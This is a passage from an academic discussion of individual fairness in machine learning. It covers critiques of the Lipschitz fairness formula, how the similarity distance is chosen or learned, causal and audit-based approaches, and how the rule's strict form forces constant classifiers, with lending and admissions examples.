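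Fleisher gives a general recipe for such cases. He starts with any model that satisfies the formula and makes the same arbitrary change to everyone's result, so that each person is worse off and could reasonably object. The differences between people's results stay within the allowed limits, so the changed model still satisfies the formula. He concludes that treating similar people similarly is at best a necessary condition of fairness.

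Fleisher has several replies to a defender of the formula who might say that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. On one influential view, associated with John Rawls, justice is fairness. On another, fair treatment is treatment that the decision-maker can justify to the person concerned, and neither system's decisions could be justified in that way. He adds that if a rejected applicant called the college "unfair", nobody would feel the need to correct the word.

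These replies put Fleisher at odds with Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose the college has only one possible applicant, who is well qualified, and rejects her. By their definition this cannot be unfair, because there is nobody to compare her with. Fleisher's reasons for calling the rejection unfair would still apply. The disagreement is partly about what the word "fairness" means, but Fleisher's last reply does not depend on settling that. If fairness is so narrow that a college can reject everyone fairly, then showing that a model is fair does much less to show that it is acceptable.

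Räz points out that rejecting everybody is not necessarily discrimination, because it puts no group at a relative disadvantage. It would also be expensive for a college that needs students. He therefore looked for manipulations that satisfy the formula but hurt particular people.

The simplest change reflects all the scores around the threshold, which reverses their order. With a threshold of 0.5, each new score is 1 minus the old one. Every gap between scores stays the same size, so the formula still holds, but every decision flips, except for applicants exactly on the threshold. If the original model made the right decision for 90% of applicants, the new one does so for about 10%, so somebody would soon notice the problem.

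Folding is harder to spot, because it reverses the order only within a chosen range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, the new scores are:

- the old score, if it was below 0.5
- 1 minus the old score, if it was between 0.5 and 0.6
- the old score minus 0.2, if it was above 0.6

| Applicant | Original score | Reflected score | Folded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49, refuse | 0.51, approve | 0.49, refuse |
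| B | 0.52, approve | 0.48, refuse | 0.48, refuse |
| C | 0.56, approve | 0.44, refuse | 0.44, refuse |
| A much stronger applicant | 0.80, approve | 0.20, refuse | 0.60, approve |

Folding never moves two people's scores farther apart, just as folding a strip of paper never moves two points on it farther apart. The new score rises or falls at the same rate as the old score rises, so the gap between two people's new scores can't be larger than the gap between their old ones. A model that satisfied the formula before the fold therefore still satisfies it afterwards, whatever distance the regulator chose. Yet A, who had the lowest score of the four, is now ahead of B and C.

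A lender could use this against a group. Suppose half the women and half the men score 0.8, the other women score 0.58, and the other men score 0.3. Before the fold, the lender approves all the women and half the men. The fold changes 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.58 to 0.42, but leaves 0.3 the same. The lender now approves only half the women, but still approves the same half of the men.

The formula misses this because the lender would also have refused a man with an original score of 0.58, but no man had that score. Räz acknowledges that the trick therefore works only when the groups have different distributions of scores. Comparing approval rates would show that only women had lost loans. Checking whether stronger applicants still outrank weaker ones would reveal the fold. Räz recommends adding requirements of both kinds, since a rule about distances is too weak if order also matters.

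### Replacing people with groups

The critics discussed so far accept that the formula may be a necessary condition of fairness. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, thinks it should not be treated even as that, because there is no principled way to decide how similar two people are.

One proposal is to count people as similar if they match on the features that predict the outcome. If the task is to predict who will like the next James Bond film, finding those features would probably take a second algorithm. Eva asks how anyone would know that the second algorithm was fair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another distance, which would require another algorithm, and so on without end. Testing it another way would raise the question of why the Lipschitz condition applies only to the first. If nobody tests it, the verdict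 on the first algorithm depends on blind faith in the second. Equally accurate algorithms might also select different features and produce different distances. People could judge similarity instead, but Fleisher worries that they may be biased.

Eva prefers a rule called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts. If 85% of women and 80% of men repay their loans, women's scores should be 0.05 higher on average. The repayment rates determine how similar the two groups are, so nobody has to decide whether A resembles C.

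He splits the rule into two halves. The first requires the gap in average scores to be no larger than the gap in base rates, which is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of people. The second, which the formula lacks, requires the gap in scores to be no smaller, so groups with different base rates must get different average scores. A model that gave everybody the same low score would fail this second half whenever the groups' base rates differed.

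But base rate tracking does not measure what happens inside a group. If the model swaps the scores of a well-qualified woman and a badly qualified one, the average for women does not change. Eva replies that one swap is not unfair to women as a group, and that other group tests, such as comparing error rates, would detect many swaps. Still, the well-qualified woman loses her loan, which individual fairness was meant to prevent.

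The rule also misses Fleisher's inflated risk scores, since raising everyone's score by 0.1 leaves the difference between any two averages unchanged. Eva allows for a version that compares ratios instead of differences. That version would catch this change if the groups' averages differed, but it would miss a model that doubled everyone's score.

If Eva is right, researchers should stop testing fairness with the shared formula, while engineers could go on testing robustness with it. But his argument seems too strong. People can recognise easy cases without a general method for measuring similarity. A and C have identical finances, and anyone who thinks sex is irrelevant to lending can say that they are alike without a second algorithm. That takes a moral judgment, but so does deciding to compare women with men.

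### How far the unifiers can answer

Most of these cases have equivalents in robustness, which a unifier can use to defend the merger. A classifier that labels every photograph a stop sign is perfectly robust, and one that swaps the labels for stop signs and speed limit signs is exactly as robust as it was before the swap. Both would cause crashes, but engineers respond by also requiring accuracy, not by redefining robustness. The unifier can say that a lender likewise needs more than the formula, and that Fleisher and Räz have shown why "fairness" is a bad name for the formula without showing that the two properties differ.

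This is a good defence of the merger, but the comparison is not quite even, because the formula defines robustness but is at most one condition of fairness. The classifier that calls everything a stop sign is useless but still robust, whereas the college that rejects everybody is not really fair. Safety would be a better counterpart to fairness, since it also requires more than the formula. Unifiers can claim only that global robustness and a certain kind of consistency between people are one property. That is less than Dwork and colleagues wanted, since they offered the formula as a way of capturing fairness. It also makes the first and third views compatible, since someone can believe that the formula describes a single property and that this property is not fairness.

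Ben-David and colleagues' objection needs a separate answer, because it does not depend on bad models that pass the test. The unifier can reply that ranking the decisions does not change which models pass, and that if a verifier proves a model has no violations, there are no victims to identify. This seems right for models that pass, but Ben-David and colleagues expect that perfectly fair models will be unavailable in most real situations. A lender may have to choose between two models that each violate the formula on ten pairs of applicants, where each pair is a woman and a man with the same finances. One model refuses the woman in all ten pairs, and the other refuses the woman in five and the man in five. Because the violations are equal in number and size, a robustness engineer would have no reason to prefer either model, but the women who apply would have reason to prefer the second.

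The unifier's defence also assumes that a fair lender must satisfy the formula, but the loan officer who approved A and refused D appears to be a counterexample. Their files were identical, but D was about to lose her job, so she would struggle to argue that the officer had been unfair. The unifier could answer that the distance should compare the two women, not just their files. Dwork and colleagues defined it between people. The officer may well have satisfied the formula on that reading, because A and D differed in a way that mattered for repayment. But a model that receives only the files cannot tell the women apart, and neither can a program that checks the model. Global robustness avoids this problem because its definition concerns only the inputs that the model receives.

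## Whether choosing the distance is a detail or the whole question

The loan officer who approved A and refused D, although their files were identical, satisfies the formula if the distance between the two women is set large enough. Any lender can defend any model by choosing the distance this way. Unifiers treat the distance as a setting that each user of the formula chooses. Their critics think that choosing the distance amounts to deciding what is fair, and that the formula therefore adds little.

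### A distance for every model

Yeom and Fredrikson proved the result that makes this dispute hard to avoid. Take any model f and define the distance between two people as the difference between their outcomes:

d_f(x, x′) = D(f(x), f(x′)).

1. This is a legitimate distance. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, because D has all these properties.
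2. The model is individually fair under d_f. The rule requires D(f(x), f(x′)) to be no larger than d_f(x, x′), and the two are equal.
3. No smaller distance would work. If some distance were below d_f for even one pair, the model would violate the rule on that pair.

The distance d_f is called the model's minimal metric. Suppose a lender approves every man and refuses every woman. The minimal metric puts any two people of the same sex at distance 0 and every woman at distance 1 from every man. Under that distance, the lender is individually fair. The formula therefore rules out no model unless somebody fixes the distance on other grounds.

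The proof also applies to robustness. A classifier that confuses stop signs with speed limit signs is globally robust under the distance that its own labels define, so the theorem doesn't separate the two properties. The theorem troubles engineers less because they can often choose the distance independently of the classifier, for example from the size of a sensor's errors.

Yeom and Fredrikson also suggest a use for the theorem. People may find it easier to judge a distance than to invent one, so a regulator could work out the distance under which an existing model is fair and then decide whether that distance is acceptable. For example, if a hiring model is fair under a distance that is 0 between applicants who differ only in race, the model does not use race directly.

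The minimal metric of a large network is as complicated as the network, so looking at it would teach a regulator little. Linear models are easier. Among distances that weight each feature separately, exactly one is minimal for a linear model, and it adds up the differences in the features, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. Suppose the lender's scores come from this formula, with income and debt both rescaled so that $100,000 is 1:

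score = 3 · income − debt + 0.07 (for men only) − 0.61.

This gives A, B and C their usual scores of 0.49, 0.52 and 0.56. The minimal distance is

3 · (difference in income) + (difference in debt) + 0.07 (if the sexes differ).

| Pair | Distance | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.04 |

B's and C's scores differ by less than the distance between them because B's higher income partly makes up for what she loses by being a woman. But the distance can't be reduced to match, because a woman earning 40 and a man earning 41 differ in sex and income by the same amounts as B and C, and their scores are 0.10 apart.

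A regulator can now see that the model gives a difference in sex the same weight as a difference of about $2,300 in income. Most people could object to that without a complete theory of who is similar to whom. A weight on postcode would be harder to judge, since postcode may stand in for ethnicity.

### What goes into the file

A lender can also weaken the rule by changing which facts the distance compares. The rule requires nothing if no two files are the same and any two different files are at distance 1. Räz notes that adding a DNA sequence, a picture of the face or a fingerprint would make every file unique.

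The plain distance is open to this trick because any two different values of a category are at distance 1 from each other. If the lender adds the application number to each file as a category, every applicant is at distance 1 from every other.

Räz points out that the problem depends on how much weight the distance gives to features that identify individuals, and that the distance need not be all-or-nothing for it to arise. If the application number counted for only 0.05, the lender could still give any two applicants chances five percentage points apart for no reason.

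He also examines a version that compares people only by their true chance of the outcome, such as repaying a loan, and ignores their features. Two people count as alike only if their chances are exactly equal. With detailed files, hardly any two people will meet that condition, so the rule will rarely apply. Rounding the chances would help, but somebody would then have to decide how coarsely to round.

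An engineer could disable a robustness rule in the same way, by attaching a serial number to every photograph. She would gain nothing from it, but a lender who wants to reject an applicant might gain a lot.

### Asking people who is similar

If lenders can't be trusted to choose the distance, perhaps a panel of experts could. Dwork and colleagues raised this possibility and asked how many questions the experts would have to answer. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs, so a panel could judge only a sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on a sample can guarantee the rule for every pair, so it aims for a weaker guarantee.

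Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, fill in the missing distances by assuming that they follow a pattern. Their experts never have to give a number. They answer questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?", and the chance that an expert picks k is

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

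If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks k 73% of the time. If they are 4 and 1, the expert does so 95% of the time. Experts therefore make most of their mistakes when the two distances are similar.

The method first uses the experts' answers to roughly estimate the distance between each pair of people. It then adjusts the weights on the features and their combinations to make those answers as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true distance as the number of people grows. In their experiments, making a model fair under the estimated distance also made it similarly fair under the true one.

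The theorem assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions. For 100 people there are 485,100 questions, so even a tenth is nearly 50,000 answers. It also assumes that a true distance exists and that experts' mistakes are random.

Fleisher doubts that the mistakes are random. He cites decades of psychological research on unconscious biases, including biases about race and gender. Averaging removes random errors but leaves shared ones. Suppose the true distance between A and C is 0, but experts tend to see a distance of 0.05, each with a random error of about 0.10. The average of 100 experts will typically be within 0.01 of 0.05, and the average of 10,000 will be within 0.001, so adding experts brings the average closer to 0.05 rather than to the true distance.

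He still wants to consult people. Moral philosophers also rely on judgments about particular cases, but they check those judgments against principles and theories. He advises using a learned distance alongside tests of group fairness, which can expose a bias that shows up only in the totals.

A recent experiment leaves out the comparison where this kind of bias would matter most. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators judged whether pairs of criminal defendants were similar, with 500 pairs from each of two groups, African-American and Caucasian. The cards showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although a heading named the group. If the annotators split evenly, the pair counted as not similar, so defendants in close cases are left without protection. A separate task concerned how large a gap in risk scores would be acceptable between two similar defendants.

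The annotators judged each group separately, so they never had to compare a black defendant with a white one. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could supply many of the distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight.

### When the same test score means different things

Even unbiased experts would first have to make a moral judgment about which facts they may fairly take into account. Fleisher illustrates this by comparing the university whose accurate model favours white applicants with one that practises affirmative action. The second university adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because the test may be biased and because black students typically have less access to preparation for it.

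Both universities take race into account, and for each there is a distance under which its model satisfies the formula. In Fleisher's example, a suitable distance for the second university would treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250. Anyone who thinks only the first university is unfair must have a reason that doesn't come from the formula.

Dwork and colleagues intended their rule to allow this. They mention adding points to SAT scores, and they suggest adjusting the distances between groups so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. They argue that existing measurements may miss potential that people never had the resources to develop. They also say that the employer who recruited only from finance made that mistake by ignoring group membership. The "awareness" in their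 paper's title is awareness of the distance, which can reflect such facts.

Other researchers define fairness as insensitivity to the sensitive attribute. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) starts from experiments in which an investigator changes the names on job applications from typically white to typically black ones and checks whether the response changes. The paper calls its goal robustness to sensitive perturbations. Its training method, SenSR, resembles training against adversarial examples. SenSR repeatedly looks for altered versions of the training data on which the model does badly, then trains the model on them. The alterations must be small according to a distance that ignores changes in certain directions.

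This works well when the attribute should make no difference. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to rate words as positive or negative and found that it rated typically white names more favourably than typically black ones. They then set the distance between any two names to 0. The average gap between the two sets of names fell from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%.

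On the Adult census data, the distance ignored differences in sex, race and the combination of other features that best predicted sex. After training with this distance, changing "husband" to "wife" left the income prediction unchanged for 93.4% of people, compared with 84.8% after ordinary training. Balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%.

An example from university admissions shows what this approach can lose. Suppose three applicants, P, Q and R, differ only in race and SAT score. One distance ignores race, while the other adds 150 points, or 0.125 of the test's range of 400 to 1600, to black applicants' scores before comparing them.

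| Pair | Distance that ignores race | Distance with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| P (white, 1400) and Q (black, 1250) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Q (black, 1250) and R (white, 1250) | 0 | 0.125 |
| P (white, 1400) and R (white, 1250) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Suppose one model uses the raw scores and gives P a 60% chance of admission and Q and R a 50% chance each. A second model uses the adjusted scores and gives P and Q a 60% chance each and R a 50% chance. Under the distance that ignores race, the first model is fair and the second is not, because the second gives Q and R different chances although they are at distance 0. Under the adjusted distance, the verdicts reverse, because P and Q are the pair at distance 0.

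No useful model could satisfy both rules. P would need the same chance as Q, and Q the same chance as R, so a white applicant with 1400 would have the same chance as one with 1250. The same argument applies to 1250 and 1100, and so on down the scale.

Fleisher concludes that a method like SenSR makes it impossible to count affirmative action as fair. That is true of the directions that Yurochkin and colleagues chose on the Adult data, where race could change by itself. But their mathematics also allows a combined direction, such as a change from white to black together with a loss of 150 points. If the distance ignored only that direction, it would be 0 between P and Q and about 0.124 between Q and R.

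So a unifier can describe even affirmative action as robustness to an unusual kind of change. But that change comes from a belief about how disadvantage has affected Q's score, and nobody would arrive at it by studying errors in test records.

### Distances built from causes

A causal model can turn such a belief into a distance. The model is a set of equations showing how each feature depends on other features and on an independent remainder. In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) use the equations to remove the influence of the sensitive attribute, then compare the remainders.

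Suppose the equation for SAT scores is

score = u for white applicants, and u − 150 for black applicants,

where u is the part of the score that race does not affect. For Q, u is 1400. If Q had been white, the equation gives a score of 1400, which makes P, not R, what Ehyaei and colleagues call Q's counterfactual twin. Twins are at distance 0, so this method produces the adjusted distance without anybody choosing it directly.

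It can also separate A and C, who have the same income and debt and have so far been the clearest case of two people who are alike. Suppose being a woman lowers an applicant's income by $5,000. Then A, a woman earning $40,000, is equivalent to a man earning $45,000, so she is a stronger applicant than C, a man earning $40,000.

Ehyaei and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition with this distance. They prove that a model that meets the condition treats twins alike and is robust to small changes, but that neither property guarantees the condition. They conclude that a linear classifier can treat all twins alike only if it uses no feature that the sensitive attribute affects. Their own equation is more permissive. A classifier that uses both race and SAT scores satisfies it by adding 150 points to black applicants' scores, which cancels the effect of race.

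They also trained networks to meet the condition and measured the share of people who had somebody within a distance of 0.05 who got a different decision. On the Adult data, it fell from 21% with ordinary training to 7%. Nearly all the improvement came from twins. The share of people whose twin got a different decision fell from 18% to 3%, while the share for whom a small change in the other features could reverse the decision rose from 4% to 5%. Accuracy fell slightly, and the method gives no guarantee for the finished classifier.

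The causal distance is only as good as the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the causal structure is known, but the people who supply it may disagree. Even if everyone accepted the figure of 150 points, the method would remove all 150, whatever caused them. A university might want to correct for a badly designed test but not for poor schooling that left students less prepared for its courses. The equation for the SAT doesn't determine whether the university should make that distinction.

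### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's most ambitious argument is that for some decisions, no correct distance exists. For example, an admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won several science competitions. The committee can't decide between them, even after it learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320.

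If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have settled the matter. Fleisher thinks the committee's hesitation is reasonable, and explains it by saying that charity and intellectual achievement have no common scale. To show that this is a problem for distances, he introduces an ideal applicant, Alice, and considers how far each of the others is from her:

1. Bridget and the original Claire are equally far from Alice, because the committee could not choose between them.
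2. Bridget and the improved Claire are equally far from Alice, because the committee still could not choose.
3. The improved Claire is closer to Alice than the original Claire, because her application is better.

No three numbers can make all of these true.

The argument assumes that applicants whom the committee can't rank must be equally far from the ideal. The formula doesn't need such a distance, since it limits how differently the committee may treat two people and leaves open which of them is better. Dwork and colleagues point out that a credit score looks like a measure of quality, but a distance over several attributes has no such clear interpretation. The committee could put Bridget at 0.05 from both versions of Claire, and the two versions at 0.01 from each other. These distances are consistent and would keep everybody's chances close together.

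Choosing 0.05 instead of 0.02 or 0.10 affects how large a gap the committee may leave between Bridget's chance and Claire's. If Fleisher is right about the values, no figure is the correct one. His argument seems to show that some distances must be partly arbitrary. That is less than he claims, but it is still awkward for a rule that is supposed to prevent arbitrary treatment.

He considers replacing the distance with a ranking that can leave some people unranked. But a ranking doesn't show how much people differ, so it would constrain their treatment less.

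### Audits that rely on nearest neighbours

Auditors who have no agreed distance often find the ten or so files in a dataset that are closest to each person's and check whether the model treated those people the same way. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that the result of such an audit can change even when the model's predictions do not.

Suppose an auditor compares A with only her nearest neighbour. Another woman with the same debt earns $39,600, and the lender refused her too. She is 0.004 from A by the plain distance, while B is 0.010 away, so the auditor finds that A and her neighbour were treated alike. If a clerk had recorded A's income as $40,500, the other woman would be 0.009 away and B only 0.005. A's nearest neighbour would then be B, who got a loan, and the auditor would find that the two were treated differently.

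Maity proves that a person's set of neighbours stays the same if no file moves by more than ε and the gap between the farthest neighbour and the nearest outsider is more than 4ε. The distance between two files changes by at most 2ε, because both may move, so in the worst case a neighbour moves 2ε farther away and an outsider comes 2ε closer. In the example, the gap is 0.006, so A's neighbour is certain to stay the same only if every recorded income is accurate to within $150.

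If the neighbours do change, the effect depends on how the auditor combines the comparisons. If the auditor averages over ten neighbours, replacing one can change the person's result by at most a tenth. In experiments on three datasets, audits based on the median, or on an average that leaves out extreme values, were more stable than those based on the worst neighbour. Unfortunately, the worst-neighbour audit is the closest match to individual fairness, which is a rule about every similar pair. Audits of COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, were much less stable than audits of the Adult data or of a dataset on bank marketing.

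The theorem guarantees only that an audit will keep comparing the same people, not that they are the right people to compare. An applicant with unusual circumstances always has ten nearest neighbours, even if they barely resemble her. Maity's experiments used ordinary geometric distance on standardised features, a common default that involves no judgment about which differences should matter.

### Pixels as a stand-in for meaning

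Unifiers can reply that robustness has the same difficulty. Engineers want a classifier to give the same answer to images that mean the same thing, and they use pixel distance because it is easy to compute. Yurochkin and colleagues note that training against adversarial examples typically relies on a simple limit on the size of the change. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the image's meaning has changed. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the largest possible amount, yet the image looks the same. Closing the two gaps in a handwritten 3 changes relatively few pixels but turns it into an 8.

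The remedies are similar too. Olson and colleagues use chest X-rays as an example of individual fairness, with experts judging which of two X-rays is closer to a third in its evidence of pneumonia. They suggest the same method for computer vision and robotics, where fair treatment may not be at stake.

This reply shows that robustness also needs a choice of distance, and that the usual choice is often bad. The two choices still differ in how people can discover a mistake. An engineer knows her distance is wrong if two images within the tolerance show different signs, and anyone who can read road signs will agree with her. Two universities could agree about P's and Q's schooling, the design of the test and how P and Q would each perform as students, but still disagree about whether P and Q are alike, and more evidence might not resolve that disagreement.

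Another reply is that the distance does contain moral judgments, and that this is an advantage of the formula. Lenders and universities already use credit scores or combinations of grades and test results to decide who is comparable to whom, and Dwork and colleagues want those measures made public. Fleisher agrees that a distance could be useful for collecting fairness judgments people have already made, as long as those judgments are consistent. Räz agrees that people should state their choices about fairness openly, but sees no reason they must do so with a distance. A requirement that stronger applicants never rank below weaker ones is also an explicit choice, and no distance can express it.

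Choosing the distance is more than a detail, even though the distance is mathematically a parameter, as unifiers maintain. Every model passes under some distance, so whoever sets it largely decides which models fail. An engineer working on a road-sign classifier can set it alone and correct it when the classifier misreads a sign. But a lender who sets it alone is judging its own conduct. That is why Dwork and colleagues wanted an outside body to set the distance, a requirement the formula does not include.

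## Where the rule should apply: borderline cases and people who do not exist

Once an outside body has set a sensible distance, it still has to decide which pairs of inputs the rule covers. If the rule covers every pair within the tolerance, almost no useful classifier can pass, whether it classifies road signs or loan applications.

### Why the strict rule forces one answer on everybody

The strict rule is that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same decision. It causes trouble when the input space is connected, which means roughly that it is all in one piece. More exactly, nobody can split a connected space into two non-empty parts so that every point has a little room around it belonging entirely to its own part. The incomes from nothing to $100,000 form a connected space. On such a space, a classifier that obeys the strict rule gives everyone the same answer:

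1. Suppose it approves some inputs and refuses others. The approved inputs and the refused inputs then split the space into two non-empty parts.
2. Take any approved input. By the rule, the classifier also approves everything within δ of it, so this input has room around it that belongs entirely to the approved part.
3. The same goes for any refused input.
4. Nobody can split a connected space like this, so one of the parts must be empty.

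For incomes, the proof goes from one end of the scale to the other in small steps. If the tolerance is $1,000, a hundred steps lead from an income of nothing to one of $100,000. No step may change the decision, so the people at the two ends must get the same one. With a tolerance of one cent, it takes ten million steps, but the two people must still get the same decision.

The result holds for both properties. Boetius and Leue state it for robustness, and Ben-David and colleagues state it for fairness under the Lipschitz condition. Under that condition, any two people closer than 1/L must get the same yes-or-no decision, so the same proof applies. The proof also covers decisions with more than two possible answers. Gupta and colleagues, in their experiments on small photographs, use a tolerance of 8/255 of a pixel's full range. Any photograph can be turned into any other in 32 steps of that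 size, so a classifier whose answer never changed from one step to the next would have to give every photograph the same label.

Categorical features change the result, because no small step leads from one category to another. With the plain distance and a tolerance below 1, an input space that includes sex splits into two pieces, women's files and men's files, and the proof applies to each piece separately. All women must get the same decision and so must all men, but the two decisions may differ. Suppose a lender records income, debt, sex, home ownership and one of three kinds of employment. These categories form 12 combinations, so a robust lender has 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies, none of which uses income or debt. A fairness distance that ignores sex merges the combinations in pairs, leaving six pieces and 64 policies.

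CertiFair and *Fairify* both divide the input space by category. Athavale and colleagues point out that a network can then pass only if changing a number never changes its decision unless a category changes too. They conclude that this approach suits fairness but not robustness. But it doesn't seem to suit all kinds of fairness, because a lender needs income to matter too. Fairness with a tolerance on income implies robustness in income, so a network could again pass only if a change in income alone never changed its decision.

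Dependency fairness is the exception because it compares A with C but never A with B. Its comparisons therefore don't form a chain along the income scale, and a lender can satisfy it with a cutoff at any income.

### Driving ages and dimmer switches

Legal rules with sharp cutoffs run into the same problem. Suppose the minimum age for driving is 16. Somebody who turns 16 today may drive, but somebody who turns 16 tomorrow may not. If a one-day difference in age is never enough to justify different treatment, the law must license both newborns and 16-year-olds or neither, because about 5,800 one-day steps connect the two ages.

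Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, put the maxim "treat like cases alike" into mathematical form. They reject the charge that it is empty, because they can derive other principles from it, including Aristotle's principle of proportionality. But they find it more demanding than its supporters suggest, because it decides "far more cases than we would want". An earlier version with the same title (Johnson, 2018) was harsher. It called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" and denied that it gives a moral reason for any particular decision. The constant classifier illustrates both complaints. Once the lender has decided one case, the strict rule settles all the others, but it gives the lender no reason to approve everybody rather than refuse everybody.

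One response is to keep the line but make less depend on which side of it a case falls. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a legal rule smooth if a gradual change in its input causes a gradual change in its output, as with a dimmer switch. Somebody who has barely crossed the line into crime could get a sentence that reflects how little they crossed it by, which is close to a Lipschitz condition on sentences.

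Segev's *Continuity in Morality and Law* (2021) examines the usual argument for such rules, which is that the law should often be continuous because morality usually is and the law should usually follow morality. For example, a defensive act that is almost reasonable is morally close to one that is reasonable, so it seems wrong to punish the first severely and the second not at all. Segev accepts that there are reasons for continuity but also finds reasons against it, and thinks we often lack the evidence to know how continuous the law should be in a particular context.

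Sandroni and Katz (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, give a reason to doubt that smooth rules are generally possible. Treating a case that is 60% of the way to being a crime as 60% of a crime requires ranking the cases in between. They argue that people generally cannot rank such cases, and that this is why courts choose one category or the other. Sharp lines, however, produce foreseeable errors. Berg, in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, describes how the US Supreme Court used age as a proxy for culpability when it restricted the punishment of juveniles. Because the proxy is imperfect, some juveniles are certain to get less punishment than they deserve.

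### Four repairs and one lender

The constant-classifier proof works because if every adjacent pair in a chain gets the same decision, the whole chain does. Every repair blocks this inference, either by exempting some pairs or by replacing "same decision" with a looser requirement.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. It is 0.50 at $40,000 and rises by 0.02 for every $1,000. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50, and the tolerance is $2,000, so similar applicants can differ by up to 0.04 in score. Only applicants scoring between 0.46 and 0.54, whose incomes are between $38,000 and $42,000, can be similar to someone who gets the opposite decision. The repairs treat these applicants differently.

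| Income | Score | Plain cutoff | Extra answer | Confidence threshold of 0.54 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $37,000 | 0.44 | refuse | refuse | refuse, rule applies | 44% chance |
| $39,000 | 0.48 | refuse | "not robust here" | refuse, exempt | 48% chance |
| $41,000 | 0.52 | approve | "not robust here" | approve, exempt | 52% chance |
| $43,000 | 0.56 | approve | approve | approve, rule applies | 56% chance |

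The extra answer comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). The classifier gives this answer, which means it is not robust at the input, when its two most probable answers are closer than a threshold determined by the Lipschitz constants. A pair of similar inputs passes if both get the same ordinary answer or if at least one gets the extra answer. For this lender, giving the extra answer to scores from 0.48 to 0.52 would be enough, because the nearest approved and refused applicants would then be $2,000 apart. The wider band from 0.46 to 0.54 also guarantees that nobody with an ordinary answer has a similar applicant on the other side of the original cutoff.

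This works well for a road-sign classifier, because the car can slow down or take another photograph when the classifier flags a reading as unreliable. Boetius and Leue add that the extra answer allows a network to be unstable on images of pure noise, where stability has no value.

A lender also has to decide what to do with applicants who get the extra answer. Suppose it sends them to a loan officer, who approves half. An applicant earning $37,990 has no chance of a loan, and one earning $38,010 has a 50% chance. The single jump at $40,000 has become two smaller ones, at $38,000 and $42,000, and neither violates the rule, because the rule treats the extra answer as a match for any other. More grades of treatment would make each jump smaller. With four grades between refusal and approval, the chance could rise in steps of 20 percentage points, which begins to resemble Kolber's dimmer switch.

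Athavale and colleagues use a confidence threshold, which changes none of the model's decisions but limits the rule to pairs where the model is confident about at least one of the two inputs. They reason that a good network should be unsure near the decision boundary, so low confidence is a warning. They can also search for the lowest threshold at which a given network passes, which gives an engineer an idea of which answers to trust. For this lender, that threshold is 0.54.

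For fairness, the exemption removes protection from the people who need it most, those close enough to the cutoff for a small bias in scores to change the decision. Suppose the lender adds 0.04 to every man's score. A woman earning $39,000 scores 0.48 and is refused, while a man with the same income scores 0.52 and gets a loan. The model is at most 54% confident about either of them, so the rule doesn't apply. The same is true of every woman who would have got a loan as a man with the same income, since a 0.04 bonus can change a decision only if the original score was within 0.04 of the cutoff. At a threshold of 0.56 or higher, even A and C would be exempt.

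The remedy is to apply the exemption only to some comparisons. Comparisons along the income scale need it, because they form the chain that makes the strict rule unworkable. Comparisons between people who differ only in sex form no such chain, so a regulator can enforce dependency fairness for everybody, including borderline applicants. Robustness and fairness therefore need different settings for a reason unrelated to distance, even if someone who treats them as one property could call the exemption one more adjustable setting. The reason is that a borderline answer can be unreliable without being unfair, while discrimination is unfair even when the answer is borderline.

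A lender could also abuse the threshold by shrinking every score's distance from 0.50 by a factor of ten, so that 0.90 becomes 0.54 and 0.10 becomes 0.46. No decision changes, but the model's confidence never exceeds 55%, so a rule with a threshold of 0.55 no longer covers any applicant. A lender that uses only the decisions loses nothing. An engineer who did the same to a sign classifier would have one that never identified a stop sign with high confidence, and its certificate would cover no signs.

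The third repair is to let similar applicants' scores differ by up to a set amount. If the permitted gap is 0.05, this lender passes everywhere without exemptions, because similar applicants' scores never differ by more than 0.04. Small differences can add up along the chain, so the scores don't have to be constant. This suits both properties when the output is a quantity, such as an interest rate or the angle of a steering wheel. It helps little when the lender then applies a cutoff. Applicants earning $39,990 and $40,010 have scores 0.0004 apart, but one gets a loan and the other doesn't.

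Under Dwork and colleagues' lottery, the chance of approval changes gradually. The applicant earning $39,000 has a 48% chance and the one earning $41,000 has a 52% chance. But if the lender draws separately for each of them, they will get different decisions about half the time. Two people with identical files and a 50% chance each will also get different decisions half the time, although the plain cutoff would always have treated them the same.

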